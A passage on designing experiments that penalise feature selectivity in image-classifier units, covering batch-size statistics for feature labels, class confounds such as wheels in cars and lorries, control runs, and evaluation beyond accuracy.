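Labels would be the main difficulty, since every training batch needs them. A feature found in 1% of pictures appears on average in fewer than three pictures in a batch of 256, and about 8% of those batches don't contain it at all. A batch of 4,096 has about 41 examples on average. Small batches also create false matches. With 100 independent features unrelated to a unit, the best match in a batch of 256 will typically have a correlation of about 0.17 by chance, compared with about 0.04 in a batch of 4,096. Colour would be a sensible feature to start with because a program can label it automatically. For textures and parts, the experimenters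 could use an image model to label the training pictures and have people check a sample.

When a feature occurs mainly in particular classes, penalizing selectivity for the feature also penalizes selectivity for those classes. If only cars and lorries have wheels, for example, a loss of accuracy from penalizing wheel selectivity could come from reducing either kind of selectivity. The experimenters could avoid this by computing the correlation within each class, such as by comparing cars whose wheels are visible with cars whose wheels are hidden. A unit that responds equally to all cars would then score zero for wheels.

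Some of the controls can come straight from the class experiments:

- Train other networks with the same penalty but shuffled feature labels, to measure the harm done by the extra term itself.
- Search for the rotation that maximises feature selectivity, to see whether it has moved from units to other directions.
- Leave some features out of the penalty and measure them afterwards, since units may simply switch to features that the penalty doesn't cover.
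- Apply the penalty to early and late layers separately, and start it at different epochs.

The experiment would also require training many networks at each penalty strength. Leavitt and Morcos found a gain of only two percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, and an effect that small is easy to miss with a handful of training runs.

Finally, the experimenters should compare the networks on more than overall accuracy. A network with fewer wheel-selective units might match an ordinary network on most classes but do worse on lorries, or match it on familiar lorries but do worse on lorries seen from a new angle. It might also lose less accuracy than the ordinary network when the wheels are hidden, which would suggest that it had learned to rely on something other than wheels.
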